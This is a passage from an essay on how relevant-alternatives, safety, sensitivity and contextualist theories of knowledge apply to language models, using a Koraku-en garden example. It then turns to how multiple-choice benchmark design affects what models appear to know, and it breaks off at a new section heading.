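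It is debatable whether Gemma knows who makes the bus. If its answer is what it believes, it believes something false and doesn't know. The probe is in effect a new second part built by the researchers. Someone who measured the light entering Sam's eyes could tell Judy from Trudy, but that wouldn't mean Sam could. However, the models' own "True" judgements also ranked answers better than their probabilities of producing those answers did, so the models could recognise some answers they were unlikely to give. People with a name on the tip of their tongue are in a similar position, and we often say they know the name.

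Much larger models show a similar gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since overtaken, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent directly, and 11 to 12 per cent even when they could reason first. Less popular facts were harder to recall, and so were some facts when the question was reversed. For example, a model might give the location of Ikeda Tsunamasa's garden but fail to name who began the garden in Okayama. Since reasoning recovers many of the missing facts, a claim about what a model can discriminate should specify how much reasoning the model was allowed.

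*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a method that needs no probe. It gives the model the first token of the correct answer, lets it produce the rest, and compares the result with what the model produces from the first tokens of comparable wrong answers. A correct completion is better evidence than a probe's score that the model itself can use the information, though only with a hint that an ordinary user couldn't give.

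### Sensitivity and safety

Philosophers after Goldman defined the required ability in two main ways. Both refer to the basis of a belief, which is the method or evidence that produced it.

A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it on the same basis were it false. To check this, we imagine a situation where the claim is false but which is otherwise as much like the actual one as possible, and ask whether the person would still believe the claim on that basis. Robert Nozick made sensitivity a condition of knowledge in 1981. In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly explains why the condition has to mention the basis. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her that he was well, so she would still believe it. But she would believe it because of what they said, not because she had seen him, so her actual belief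 is sensitive.

A belief is safe if it is true in all the situations that could easily have come about in which the person forms it on the same basis. Ernest Sosa's version is that if S were to believe p, p would be true. This is the contrapositive of sensitivity but isn't equivalent to it, because a statement about what would have happened doesn't imply its contrapositive. In David Lewis's example, Olga would still have gone to the party if Boris had gone, but it doesn't follow that Boris would have stayed away if Olga had stayed away.

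A belief can meet either condition without the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes Mary, whose unreliable thermometer happens to show her temperature correctly. Had her temperature been different, her son would have distracted her and she would have formed no belief about it. Her belief is therefore sensitive, but it isn't safe, because the thermometer could easily have misled her. Conversely, the belief that no hoax has fooled everyone who ever wrote about the garden is safe if no such hoax could easily have happened, but it isn't sensitive, because a victim of the hoax would believe it too. Nozick held that people don't know claims of this kind, which is why he had to give up closure.

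The answer "Okayama" is sensitive for both model A and model B, because the training text would have been different if the garden were elsewhere. Safety, as stated so far, doesn't distinguish the models either. The garden has been in Okayama for more than three centuries and could not easily have been anywhere else, so the belief that it is there counts as safe even if a model picked the city at random. Beliefs in mathematics raise the same problem. Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, discusses Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who believes that 12 × 13 = 156 because a broken calculator displayed that number at random. The belief could not have been false, but he doesn't know it is true.

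The usual remedy is to also consider other claims the person could easily have come to believe on the same basis, such as 12 × 13 = 157. On this broader version, model A's answer is unsafe if a user could easily have asked it about the Mito garden instead, but model B's can still be safe. In this example, the broader kind of safety tests what happens when the question changes, whereas sensitivity tests what happens when the world changes.

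A system that picks its words partly by chance may also fail to meet broader safety. Suppose that model B gives "Okayama" a probability of 95 per cent and "Tokyo" 5 per cent, and prints "Okayama", though it could have printed "Tokyo" in reply to the same question. Timothy Williamson's version of safety tolerates no error in any nearby case, so it suggests that the model doesn't know the answer. A weaker version requires only that the belief be true in the great majority of nearby cases. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* points out, this implies that people know, before they hear the result, that their lottery tickets will lose, which many philosophers deny. A developer could remove this source of error by making the model always choose its most probable token, and the model might then know something it didn't know before, even though its weights hadn't changed.

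### The same ability in different surroundings

Henry's eyes and brain are the same whether or not there are copies of barns nearby. If the copies deprive him of knowledge, then what a person knows depends on their surroundings as well as their abilities.

The verdict that Henry doesn't know is famous but disputed. The philosopher William Lycan rejects it, and Gendler and Hawthorne (2005), in *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, suggest that the ordinary concept of knowledge may never have supported a stable "no" in this case. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, presented a version to people in streets and parks in New Jersey and New York. In it, a tornado has destroyed most of a district's houses, the townspeople have put up façades, and a driver points at a real house. On a scale from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows"), the average rating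 was 4.11 when he had not yet passed any façades, compared with 5.05 for his knowledge that he had seen a cow. The 169 people in the analysis were thus somewhat less willing to say he knew about the house, but on average they still said he did. Older participants were less willing than younger ones, though later studies did not reproduce this age difference.

Model A is in Henry's position. If the lords of Mito had never built a garden, the model's association between "Koraku-en" and "Okayama" would have worked well, and few people would have objected to saying that it knew where the garden was. The garden they built in Tokyo has the same role as the copies of barns. People who think that Henry knows he sees a barn therefore have a reason to say that model A knows where the Ikeda garden is.

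A model's surroundings include the place where people use it. Suppose a tourist office in Okayama installs model A, and visitors ask only about the local garden. A question about the Mito garden is then as remote as a copy of a barn in Sweden, Goldman's example of a possibility that may be too distant to matter. If a national railway desk installs the same model, such questions come up every day. If the verdict about Henry is right, model A could know where the Ikeda garden is when it is used in the tourist office but not when it is used at the railway desk.

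A model that searches documents can be in the same position. Suppose someone has filled its collection with forged pages that put gardens in the wrong cities. The model can't recognise the forgeries, but it happens to retrieve a genuine page. It prints the same true answer, from the same page, as it would have with a clean collection. Prompts written to trick a model are more like the device that makes a wolf look like a dachshund. We can usually ignore them, but they become relevant where attackers use them regularly.

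Someone who thinks Henry knows can say the model knows in all these places and is merely less reliable in some. The traveller at the railway desk has reason to be careful on either view. A developer's tests of the weights can't show how often confusing questions or forged pages will come up where the traveller uses the model.

### How much to include in the basis

Sensitivity and safety both depend on what counts as the same basis. If we describe the basis of model A's answer very narrowly, as these exact weights, this exact question and a rule that always picks the most probable token, then the Mito question has a different basis and model A's answer is safe after all. So is any correct answer about a stable fact. If we describe the basis very broadly, as whatever the model prints, then a mistake about the maker of a bus could count against its answer about the garden, and model A would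 know almost nothing. This is a case of the generality problem, and Zhao notes that nobody has a ready solution.

Zhao discusses an example in which the choice matters. Mia asks a customer in a soccer bar about a match, and he tells her truly that it was a tie. The fans there are reliable about who won but often wrong about scores, and he could easily have given her a score instead. If her basis is what a customer in that bar says, she could easily have formed a false belief on the same basis, but not if her basis is a customer's statement that the match was a tie. Similarly, a model might be reliable about which city a garden is in but unreliable about when its construction began. It isn't obvious whether the model's errors about dates should count against its answers about cities.

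Williamson describes bases very narrowly, so that seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf are different bases, and this gives the right result for Oscar. But he also thinks that whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he doesn't offer safety as a method for deciding individual cases. A tester therefore can't use it to find out whether a model knows something, because applying it requires already having the answer.

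Goldman's idea of a causally relevant difference offers a less circular standard. Two questions could share a basis if the internal states they produce do not differ in any way that helps cause the answer. The Ikeda and Mito questions share a basis in model A, where only the name "Koraku-en" affects the answer, but not in model C, where the name "Ikeda" also matters. Researchers could investigate this by altering parts of a model's internal state and seeing whether the answer changes, much as Meng and colleagues did with the Eiffel Tower.

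In real networks, unlike models A and C, an answer may depend slightly on thousands of numbers, so almost any two questions will differ in something that contributes to the answer. Testers have to decide how large a contribution must be to count. Two testers who choose different thresholds could disagree about whether a model knows where the garden is, even if they agree about every answer it would give.

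## Who decides which alternatives count

On Goldman's account, Henry knows that he sees a barn only if he can tell it from every relevant alternative. Goldman described two views about what makes an alternative relevant. On one view, the knower's circumstances determine a single correct set of alternatives, and the meaning of "know" includes the rules for working it out. A complete description of Henry's district would then settle whether he has to rule out a papier-mâché copy. On the other view, "know" has no such rules. People take an alternative more seriously if it seems likely, but the conversation also affects which alternatives they consider. Someone who has just attended a class on Descartes's evil demon, which deceives its victim about everything, may treat the demon as a serious possibility.

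Goldman stayed officially neutral, but he was attracted to the view that the speaker's context matters. In one version of this view, speakers' assumptions about the alternatives help determine what they are claiming, so a sceptic and an opponent can make different claims with the same words. He worried that a speaker with no definite set of alternatives in mind would then be claiming nothing. He preferred to treat "S knows that p" as a vague claim, which speakers can make more precise by specifying the alternatives.

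The teacher whose quiz offers only Okayama, Kyoto and Hiroshima says model A knows where the Ikeda garden is. A travel agent sells tickets to both Koraku-ens and has to make sure that a client doesn't go to the one in Tokyo. The agent reads the same answer and says the model doesn't know, even though the agent and the teacher could agree about everything the model can do.

### One set of alternatives for everyone

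Fred Dretske thought that the knower's circumstances settle which alternatives are relevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007), he objected that sceptics can't make it true that people know nothing just by saying so. He defined a relevant alternative as one that might have come about in the existing circumstances if the actual state of affairs had not. Stine quotes and criticises this definition in *Skepticism, Relevant Alternatives, and Deductive Closure* (1976).

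On this view either the teacher or the agent is wrong, but it is hard to say which. If Ikeda Tsunamasa had not built his garden in Okayama, he might well have chosen another site in his own domain, and Tokyo seems less likely. That suggests that Tokyo is not a relevant alternative and that the agent is wrong. But the agent is worried that the model confuses two gardens, not that a feudal lord might have built his garden elsewhere. If it counts that a second garden exists and that people ask about it, the teacher is wrong.

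Stine thought that Dretske's "might" lets in too much. She proposed that an alternative is relevant only if we have some positive grounds for believing it. She added that how much reason is enough depends on the setting, since people properly apply stricter criteria in a law court, for example, than in the street. An agent who regularly books trips to a Koraku-en in Tokyo has some reason to suspect a mix-up, while the teacher may have none. Although Stine began from objective reasons, her view allows both the agent and the teacher to be right.

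### The evaluator's context

Contextualists hold that what "knows" requires depends partly on the evaluator's situation. In Stewart Cohen's best-known example for this view, Smith, a passenger at an airport, looks at his itinerary and says he knows that his flight stops in Chicago. Mary and John, who have a very important meeting there, overhear him and worry that the itinerary contains a misprint or that the airline has changed the schedule. They agree that Smith doesn't really know, and they go to ask the airline.

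Cohen argues that both sides speak truly. If a printed itinerary isn't good enough for Smith, then people know very little of what they ordinarily claim to know. But if Mary and John are wrong, they ought to say "Smith knows that the flight stops in Chicago, but we need to check further", which Cohen finds hard to make sense of. He explains that knowledge requires justification, which comes in degrees, and that a person's reasons must be good enough to exclude the possibilities of error salient to whoever is judging whether they know. A misprint is salient to Mary and John, and Tokyo is salient to the travel agent but not to the teacher. But Cohen's version is hard to apply to language models, because it isn't clear what reasons a model has for a bare fact. Someone who thinks it has none would have to say that the teacher is wrong too.

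Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, does without justification. S knows that p if S's evidence eliminates every possibility in which p is false, except for those that "we" are properly ignoring. "Every" works here as it does when someone in a pub says that every glass is empty and means only the glasses on the table. Lewis gives rules for what we may ignore:

- *Actuality.* We may never ignore what is actually the case, so nobody knows a falsehood.
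- *Belief.* We may not ignore a possibility that S gives, or ought to give, a high enough degree of belief. If a mistake would be disastrous, even a low degree is high enough.
- *Resemblance.* If we may not ignore one possibility, we may not ignore another that saliently resembles it. This is why Henry doesn't know that he sees a barn, since the possibility that it is a copy resembles his actual situation in a district full of copies.
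- *Reliability, method and conservatism.* We may normally assume that perception, memory and testimony have worked, that a sample is representative and that the best explanation is true. We may also ignore what everyone around us is known to ignore. These permissions give way when they conflict with the prohibitions.
- *Attention.* If we are in fact thinking about a possibility, we are not ignoring it, however far-fetched it is.

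For Lewis, "we" are the people discussing S. He imagines detectives who ask whether a suspect already knew, when he bought a gun, that he was open to blackmail. They can truly say that he did, even if the suspect is a professional sceptic who never ignores any possibility.

The agent's denial is true by the rule of attention, because the agent is thinking about Tokyo. The teacher is ignoring Tokyo, but perhaps not properly, because the second garden resembles the fake barns. But Lewis requires the resemblance to be salient, and salience can vary with context. So the teacher can be right as long as nobody in the classroom is thinking about the second garden.

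This verdict also depends on what it takes to eliminate a possibility. For Lewis, a person's evidence eliminates a possibility if their experience or memory would have been different in it. Trudy's eyebrows look different to Sam from Judy's, so his evidence eliminates Trudy even though he would have taken her for Judy. Similarly, the words "Ikeda" and "Mito" presumably produce different internal states in model A, even though it prints the same answer. If those states are its evidence, then it has eliminated Tokyo and the agent is wrong. A contextualist can avoid this result by also requiring that the belief be properly based, as Tuckwell does in *The Politics of Relevant Alternatives*. A difference that doesn't affect the model's answer would then not count.

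Michael Blome-Tillmann keeps most of Lewis's theory but replaces the rule of attention with a rule of presupposition. Under this rule, speakers may not ignore any possibility compatible with what they take for granted in their conversation. The teacher's class takes it for granted that the answer is one of the three cities on the quiz, which excludes Tokyo, but the agent does not. Suppose a pupil jokes that the garden might be in Tokyo and the class carries on as before. Under Lewis's rule, the teacher's statement is no longer true while the class is thinking about the joke, but under Blome-Tillmann's it stays true because the joke didn't change what the class takes for granted.

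Keith DeRose's version uses sensitivity. In his main example, a man who was at a bank two Saturdays ago says he knows it will be open this Saturday. In a second case, a large cheque will bounce if he is wrong, his wife reminds him that banks change their hours, and he says he doesn't know. DeRose thinks both statements are true. He proposes that when someone says that S knows or doesn't know p, the standard tends to rise until S's belief in p has to be sensitive to count as knowledge.

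Model A's answer "Okayama" is already sensitive, so this rule doesn't support the travel agent until the agent says "The model doesn't know that this isn't the Tokyo garden". The model's belief that this isn't the Tokyo garden is insensitive, because if it had been the Tokyo garden, the model would still have treated it as the one in Okayama. Mentioning that belief raises the standard. DeRose, like most contextualists, accepts closure within a single context, so on his view the model doesn't know by the higher standard that the garden is in Okayama either. The teacher was still right, because the teacher applied a lower standard.

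### Knowing one thing rather than another

Schaffer argues in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism* that "knows" always refers to the same three-part relation: S knows p rather than q. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this with "Jane prefers vanilla", which may be true if the other flavour is strawberry and false if it is chocolate. Schaffer rejects the contextualist view that "knows" refers to different properties in different contexts, as "here" refers to different places.

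Model A knows that the garden is in Okayama rather than Kyoto or Hiroshima, but not that it is in Okayama rather than Tokyo. The teacher means the first and the agent denies the second, so both are right. Explaining why doesn't require a theory about high and low standards.

Schaffer and Knobe (2012), in *Contrastive Knowledge Surveyed*, tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. Participants read about Peter, who breaks into a jewellery shop, forces open a safe and steals the rubies inside. Mary, a detective, has been told there was a theft. She has Peter's fingerprints from the safe and a video of him forcing it open, but no evidence about what he took. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), participants gave an average of 4.6 to the claim that Mary knows that Peter "rather than anyone else" stole the rubies. They gave an average of 3.1 to the claim that she knows he stole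 the rubies "rather than anything else".

The difference was larger when the contrast came only from the conversation. Everyone in this experiment rated the sentence "Mary now knows that Peter stole the rubies". The average rating was 5.24 when the story said that people were asking who stole the rubies, and 2.97 when it said they were asking what Peter stole.

An invariantist can reply that Mary has no evidence about rubies, so the sentence is false in both stories. People may have agreed with it because they were attending to "Peter" and hardly noticed "rubies". Similarly, people may answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although it was Noah. Schaffer and Knobe accept that such lapses occur but doubt that they explain all of the results. The experiments are good evidence that the question under discussion affects what people will call knowledge, but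 weaker evidence that both groups were right.

### The knower's stakes

Jason Stanley and John Hawthorne defended versions of subject-sensitive invariantism. On this view, the more a person stands to lose by being wrong about something, the harder it is for that person to know it. The stakes for whoever is judging whether the person knows make no difference. At the airport, Smith has little at stake and so may well know that the flight stops in Chicago, in which case Mary and John are wrong to deny that Smith knows. They may not know it themselves, even with the same itinerary in front of them.

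The teacher and the agent are talking about the same model, so on this view they can't both be right. Which of them is right depends on what the model has at stake, and it doesn't face practical consequences such as missing a train. If only its own interests count and it has none, then high stakes for its users never make it harder for the model to know something. It would know the right dose of a drug as easily as it knows the answer to a quiz question. The same difficulty arises with people, since a railway clerk may have nothing to lose if a passenger goes to the wrong city.

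Perhaps the user's stakes count instead. One reason is that knowledge seems to be connected with action. Ichikawa (2020), in *Contextual Injustice*, favours the principle that if you know something, you can count on it, and the person who counts on a chatbot's answer is normally the user. But then the same model can, at the same moment, know where the garden is for a pupil and not know it for a travel agent. This view is close to contextualism, but the two differ when the evaluator isn't the user. On the user-stakes view, a journalist with nothing at stake who writes about the agent's use of the model would have to apply the agent's standard.

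We could also treat each conversation as a separate knower whose stakes depend on its task. This fits a model that books the train ticket itself, because it acts on its own answer. But the client still suffers if the answer is wrong, and Goddu and colleagues would say that the task belongs to the client too. The theory was designed for people who act on what they know and suffer if they are wrong. With a language model, one party can act while another suffers, and the theory doesn't settle whose stakes matter.

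Evidence that ordinary people are sensitive to stakes is also weak. Schaffer and Knobe review several studies based on DeRose's bank example. In one, by Joshua May and colleagues, people rated on a seven-point scale whether Hannah knew that the bank would be open. The average was 5.33 when little depended on it and 5.07 when a lot did. When the story also mentioned that banks sometimes change their hours, the averages were 5.30 and 4.60. The effect of stakes was only just statistically significant, and people tended to say that Hannah knew in all four versions. These results are a problem for Stanley, who relied on the opposite judgements about such cases, and for contextualists who did the same.

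### Whether the two evaluators contradict each other

On most of these theories, the evaluator helps determine which alternatives count, and the model's abilities determine whether it can rule them out. What the teacher has in mind doesn't change whether model A can tell Okayama from Tokyo. The theories still disagree about whether the teacher and the agent contradict each other.

Contextualists say that the teacher and the agent don't contradict each other, any more than two people on the phone do when one says "It's raining" and the other says "It isn't". Critics reply that the people on the phone know they aren't disagreeing, whereas the teacher and the agent would probably think they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a dispute about whether Kansas is flat, which ends as soon as one person explains that they meant "without mountains" and the other that they meant "without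 any hills". But many people still feel a conflict between two claims about knowledge after a contextualist has explained that the claims are compatible. Stephen Schiffer finds it implausible that speakers could be so badly confused by their own words.

Cohen answers that people notice some kinds of context-dependence more easily than others. They spot it at once with "I", less easily with "flat", and with "know" perhaps only after a good deal of philosophy. DeRose adds that people asked whether a sceptic's conclusion contradicts everyday claims to know things will give different answers, so many speakers must be mistaken whichever theory is right. But contextualists have the further problem of needing speakers who can adjust their standards to the situation yet can't recognise that they have done so, even when someone points it out.

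Contrastivism handles this better. The teacher could naturally say "I only meant out of those three cities", whereas "I meant that it knows by low standards" would sound strange. The agent could accept the teacher's clarification and reply "Fine, but it can't rule out Tokyo", and they would no longer disagree.

Invariantists have to explain why the agent's denial sounds right if it is false. Some say it conveys the truth that the model's answer isn't good enough for the agent to stop checking. Kent Bach suggests that a worried evaluator is no longer sure of p, and so can't consistently say that anyone knows it. That is a plausible account of Mary and John, but not of every travel agent. An agent who has just checked a map is certain that the Ikeda garden is in Okayama, and can still say that the model doesn't know this because it would have said the same about the Mito garden.

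If the teacher and the agent meet and argue, contextualists can no longer give each of them a separate standard. DeRose holds that a single conversation has a single "scoreboard". If "the model knows" is true by one speaker's standard and false by the other's, it is neither true nor false in that conversation. Ichikawa agrees that they share a standard but thinks they can still have a real dispute about which standard they ought to use. That dispute is practical, and one side may have much better reasons than the other.

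### Whether an evaluator can be wrong about what is relevant

Few contextualists accept that the evaluator simply chooses the alternatives, which would mean the teacher could never be wrong to leave out Tokyo. Most of Lewis's prohibitions apply whether or not anyone notices. If the garden had really been in Tokyo, the teacher could not have properly ignored that possibility by leaving it off the quiz.

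In a different kind of example, from Tuckwell, Mr X says at a company meeting that he knows wasteful spending is the only reason for a fall in profits. The only woman there, an able analyst called Miss Triggs, objects that changes in the economy could also be responsible. The men dismiss her objection because they don't think women understand business, and they keep saying that Mr X knows. Tuckwell argues that they are mistaken, because an alternative is relevant if a competent person raises it by exercising that competence. Miss Triggs's alternative would be relevant even if the economy had nothing to do with the fall in profits.

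Ichikawa would allow that an evaluator's claim can be true and still use the wrong standard. When a passenger falls ill on a plane and a flight attendant asks whether there is a doctor "here", the word should cover the whole cabin. If the attendant meant only one particular seat, the answer could be true, but the question would be stupid. Suppose the teacher tells a class about to visit Japan that the model knows where the garden is. On Ichikawa's view, the statement might be true by the standard of the quiz, but that is a bad standard for people about to buy tickets. On Tuckwell's view, the statement is false if a colleague who knows Japan well has already mentioned the Tokyo garden.

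### Whether raising a doubt can destroy knowledge

Lewis calls knowledge "elusive" because it disappears when we examine it. A philosopher who brings up the evil demon makes us attend to a possibility that nobody's evidence can eliminate, and while we attend to it we can't truly say that anyone knows much. But it is misleading for a contextualist to say that knowledge disappears, because the doubt only changes what the word "know" requires in the conversation. Smith and model A can still do whatever they could do before, and the claims to knowledge that people made earlier are still true.

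Critics have used this to construct strange dialogues. A visitor to a zoo says that an animal is a zebra, admits that she can't rule out a cleverly painted mule, and says "I did know, but after your question I no longer know". DeRose denies that contextualists have to accept this remark. He argues that once the possibility of a mule has been raised, she should say that she doesn't know and didn't know before. She may add only that the words "I know it's a zebra" would have been true if she had said them earlier.

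The rule of attention lets anyone undermine a claim to knowledge by raising a doubt, and Tuckwell reports that most philosophers now reject it because it makes knowledge too hard to ascribe. Lewis was aware of the problem. He thought that if a defence lawyer draws a jury's attention to a far-fetched possibility it would prefer to ignore, there may be no definite answer to whether the jurors still know that the accused is guilty. He also accepted that an imaginative person can know less than a dull one, if the people discussing the two are aware of every possibility that each considers. The same problem would arise for a language model that writes out its reasoning. If it considers Tokyo in one line and then answers "Okayama", an evaluator who reads that line can no longer ignore Tokyo, while one who reads only the answer still can.

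People don't usually react to doubts as the rule suggests. In May and colleagues' study, mentioning that banks change their hours made almost no difference when little was at stake. Schaffer and Knobe suspected the mention was too abstract to make the possibility salient. In their version, Hannah's companion says her brother once got into trouble when his bank stopped opening on Saturdays, and asks Hannah to imagine finding the door locked. The average rating fell to 3.05, compared with 5.54 when nobody raised a doubt. This fits Cohen's emphasis on salience better than the idea that a bare mention is enough. But an invariantist can explain it too, because a vivid story may make an unlikely error seem more likely than it is.

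### Who has the power to raise the standard

Under DeRose's single scoreboard, a sceptic can't make an ordinary speaker's claim false just by insisting on an impossible standard. But the sceptic can still prevent it from being true, because a claim has no truth value when the speakers' standards give different verdicts on it. Tuckwell (2021), in *Non-ideal Epistemic Contextualism*, argues that trolls can therefore spoil other people's good knowledge ascriptions by refusing to accept any reasonable standard. Blome-Tillmann's rule avoids part of the problem by letting a group decline to take the troll seriously, but the rule also lets the group decline to take Miss Triggs seriously.

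Ichikawa objects that DeRose treats all speakers as equals, although people defer to some speakers more than others. His main example is a professor whom several students accuse of sexual harassment. A colleague who says "we don't really know what happened" is asking for a high standard for knowledge. If the others accept that standard, usually nobody does anything. Ichikawa thinks people tend to defer to whoever asks for the higher standard, but he regards this as a habit they could resist, not a rule of language.

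Tuckwell explores two remedies without fully endorsing either. The first is to disregard conversational moves that people make from bad motives. The second is to set the standard by what is morally at stake in the evaluator's situation, whatever anyone says. The second works well in the travel agent's case. Tokyo would count as a relevant alternative because a client could waste a day and a fare, even if a salesperson for the model had persuaded the agent that nobody ever confuses the two gardens.

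### When the model says "I know"

If model A prints "I know that the garden is in Okayama", it is both making the knowledge claim and the subject of it. Lewis thought that when people discuss their own knowledge, it makes no difference whether we ask what the subject or the speaker is ignoring. But he also counted what the hearers are ignoring, so a travel agent who silently considers that the garden might be in Tokyo would make the model's claim false. For DeRose, a speaker's standard depends on the moves they make in the conversation, so a silent worry may not count. The claim might then be true by a standard that the agent never agreed to and would not have accepted.

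It is also unclear whether a model can ignore or presuppose anything. Blome-Tillmann's definition of presupposing requires only a disposition to use language as if one believed something to be common ground. A model that consistently writes as if there were only one Koraku-en meets that definition, whether or not it has beliefs.

The user may later copy the model's statement into an email to someone with different concerns. Timothy Williamson and Hawthorne raise this as a general objection to contextualism, because people store and pass on claims about who knows what without recording which standard applied. Lewis doubted that any general rule determines which context governs when people look back on an earlier claim, beyond interpreting the claim so that it makes sense.

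David Henderson's account comes closest to describing a public chatbot. He thinks people use "knows" to certify good sources of information, and that the standard depends on whom the source is for. A source for a group with one project has to rule out the alternatives that matter to that project, while a general-purpose source has to rule out those that matter to any community that might rely on it, including communities with a lot at stake. By that standard, model A should not tell even the teacher that it knows, because it also answers travel agents.

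With hundreds of millions of users, though, almost any alternative matters to somebody, and a model that followed Henderson's standard strictly could almost never say that it knows something. A model would be more useful if it said what it can rule out. For example, it could say that the garden is in Okayama rather than Kyoto or Hiroshima, but that it might be confusing the garden with one in Tokyo. The teacher and the agent could both use that answer without agreeing on what "know" requires, provided the model is right about which cities it can tell apart.

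## How the design of a test changes what a model appears to know

Whoever writes a multiple-choice question chooses the alternatives that the model has to rule out. Suppose a tester asks whether the Koraku-en garden that Ikeda Tsunamasa built is in Okayama, Tokyo, Kyoto or Hiroshima. The tester then writes another version with Nagoya in place of Tokyo.

Model A links the name "Koraku-en" only with Okayama, and model B can tell the two gardens apart. Both answer correctly whether or not Tokyo is on the list. A hypothetical model D links the name with both Okayama and Tokyo but can't tell which lords built which garden, so it has to guess when Tokyo is on the list. When Tokyo isn't there, model D answers correctly because the tester has ruled out Tokyo for it.

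The last column of the table shows what happens if the tester keeps Tokyo on the list but asks about the garden of the Mito lords.

| Model | Ikeda garden, Tokyo not listed | Ikeda garden, Tokyo listed | Mito garden, Tokyo listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | wrong |
| B | right | right | right |
| D | right | right half the time | right half the time |

Adding Tokyo to the list of options exposes model D but not model A, which picks Okayama no matter which lords the question mentions. Adding a wrong option tests only whether a model prefers the right answer to that option. Discriminative ability also requires the model to pick that option when it is the right answer.

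Testers often add options to make lucky guesses rarer. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of models' intuitions about training neural networks, used the same material to build questions with two, three, five and ten options. The accuracy of four models closely followed a simple formula:

accuracy = a + (1 − a) ÷ k

Here k is the number of options and a is the share of questions for which the model is certain of the right answer. If a is 0.6, the model scores 70 per cent with four options and 64 per cent with ten. But the formula assumes a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. Model D does neither, and its score depends more on which cities are on the list than on how many.

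Choosing wrong options that look like the right one is not enough either. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) replaced ordinary wrong options with those closest in spelling to the correct answer, and accuracy fell only from 90 to 85 per cent. A tester who used this method on the garden question might list Wakayama and Fukuyama but leave out Tokyo.

Researchers have also altered tests more drastically, and scores usually fall. A lower score can mean that the model never had the ability its original score suggested. But the new test may be harder, or its format may prevent the model from showing an ability it has.

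### Removing the options

Without a list of options, a model has to rule out every other answer it might give. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the options. Another model compared the answers given without options with the official ones. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent when the options were removed, and every model lost roughly 24 percentage points or more.

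Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the options rather than medical knowledge. But some of the drop occurs simply because some exam questions can't be answered without their options. One question they used asks for "the true statement" about a particular baby tooth, but many statements about it are true.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) controlled for this by having people pick out the questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. This removed more than half of the questions. On those that remained from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, scores still fell by over 20 per cent without the options, and the best models reached 60 per cent. Newer models do better. In *When Does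 Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which used a different selection from the same set, the best model scored 91 per cent with options and 77 per cent without.

Stronger models also seem to depend less on the answer options. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on one day's news. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9 per cent with options and about 71 per cent without. Without options, accuracy fell by 22 percentage points for the older and smaller GPT-4o mini, 13 for Grok 4 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro.

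A model can choose the right answer on a multiple-choice test even when its calculation is wrong. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested three leading models on the same problems with and without answer options. When a model's calculation was far off, it often reached the same wrong number in the multiple-choice version and then picked the nearest option. Sometimes it stated that its result was not listed. In these cases, a correct choice is not evidence that the model could solve the problem.

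In other cases, the free-answer test may demand more. A doctor may recognise the name of a drug but be unable to recall it. A tester can separate recognition from elimination by showing the model one option at a time and asking whether it is correct. Chandak and colleagues did this with a small model and hard maths problems. The model scored about 50 per cent, close to its 52 per cent on free answers and well below its multiple-choice score. But it often solved a problem under one of these two methods and not the other, so similar averages don't mean that the methods test the same ability.

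The format can also hide an ability. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), Google's small model Gemma 4B had to decide how urgently patients needed care. It scored 71.7 per cent in free text but only 55 per cent with lettered options. When the testers shuffled which letter went with which answer, its multiple-choice score rose to 69.8 per cent, so the original layout caused most of the apparent failure.

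### Removing the question

Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option in multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. It chose correctly 41 per cent of the time on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and 83 per cent of the time on a version of TruthfulQA with two. The right options must therefore differ detectably from the wrong ones, though this doesn't prove that a model uses the difference when it can also read the question.

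In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the answer options, without training them for the task. GPT-5 scored 55.7 per cent on a set of school science questions. Some of the successes came from superficial clues. A Gemini model was given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. This was correct because the hidden question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle.

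More often, the models used what they knew about the subject, for example by working out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question and then chose the correct answer, its guess matched the real question's meaning 83 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when it chose wrongly. A model that can work out the question has some relevant knowledge, though not necessarily the knowledge the question was meant to test.

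A model may also remember the question from its training text. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked models to reconstruct medical questions from the answer options alone, and the best models reconstructed about a quarter of them. When given the full question and options, the models averaged 88.4 per cent on the questions they could reconstruct and 81 per cent on the others. Memory of the questions may have helped a little, but it can't account for most of the score.

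A tester can guard against clues in the options by using the same list for two questions that have different answers. A model that responds only to the list will pick the same option both times and get at least one question wrong. The Ikeda and Mito questions form such a pair.

### Removing the right option

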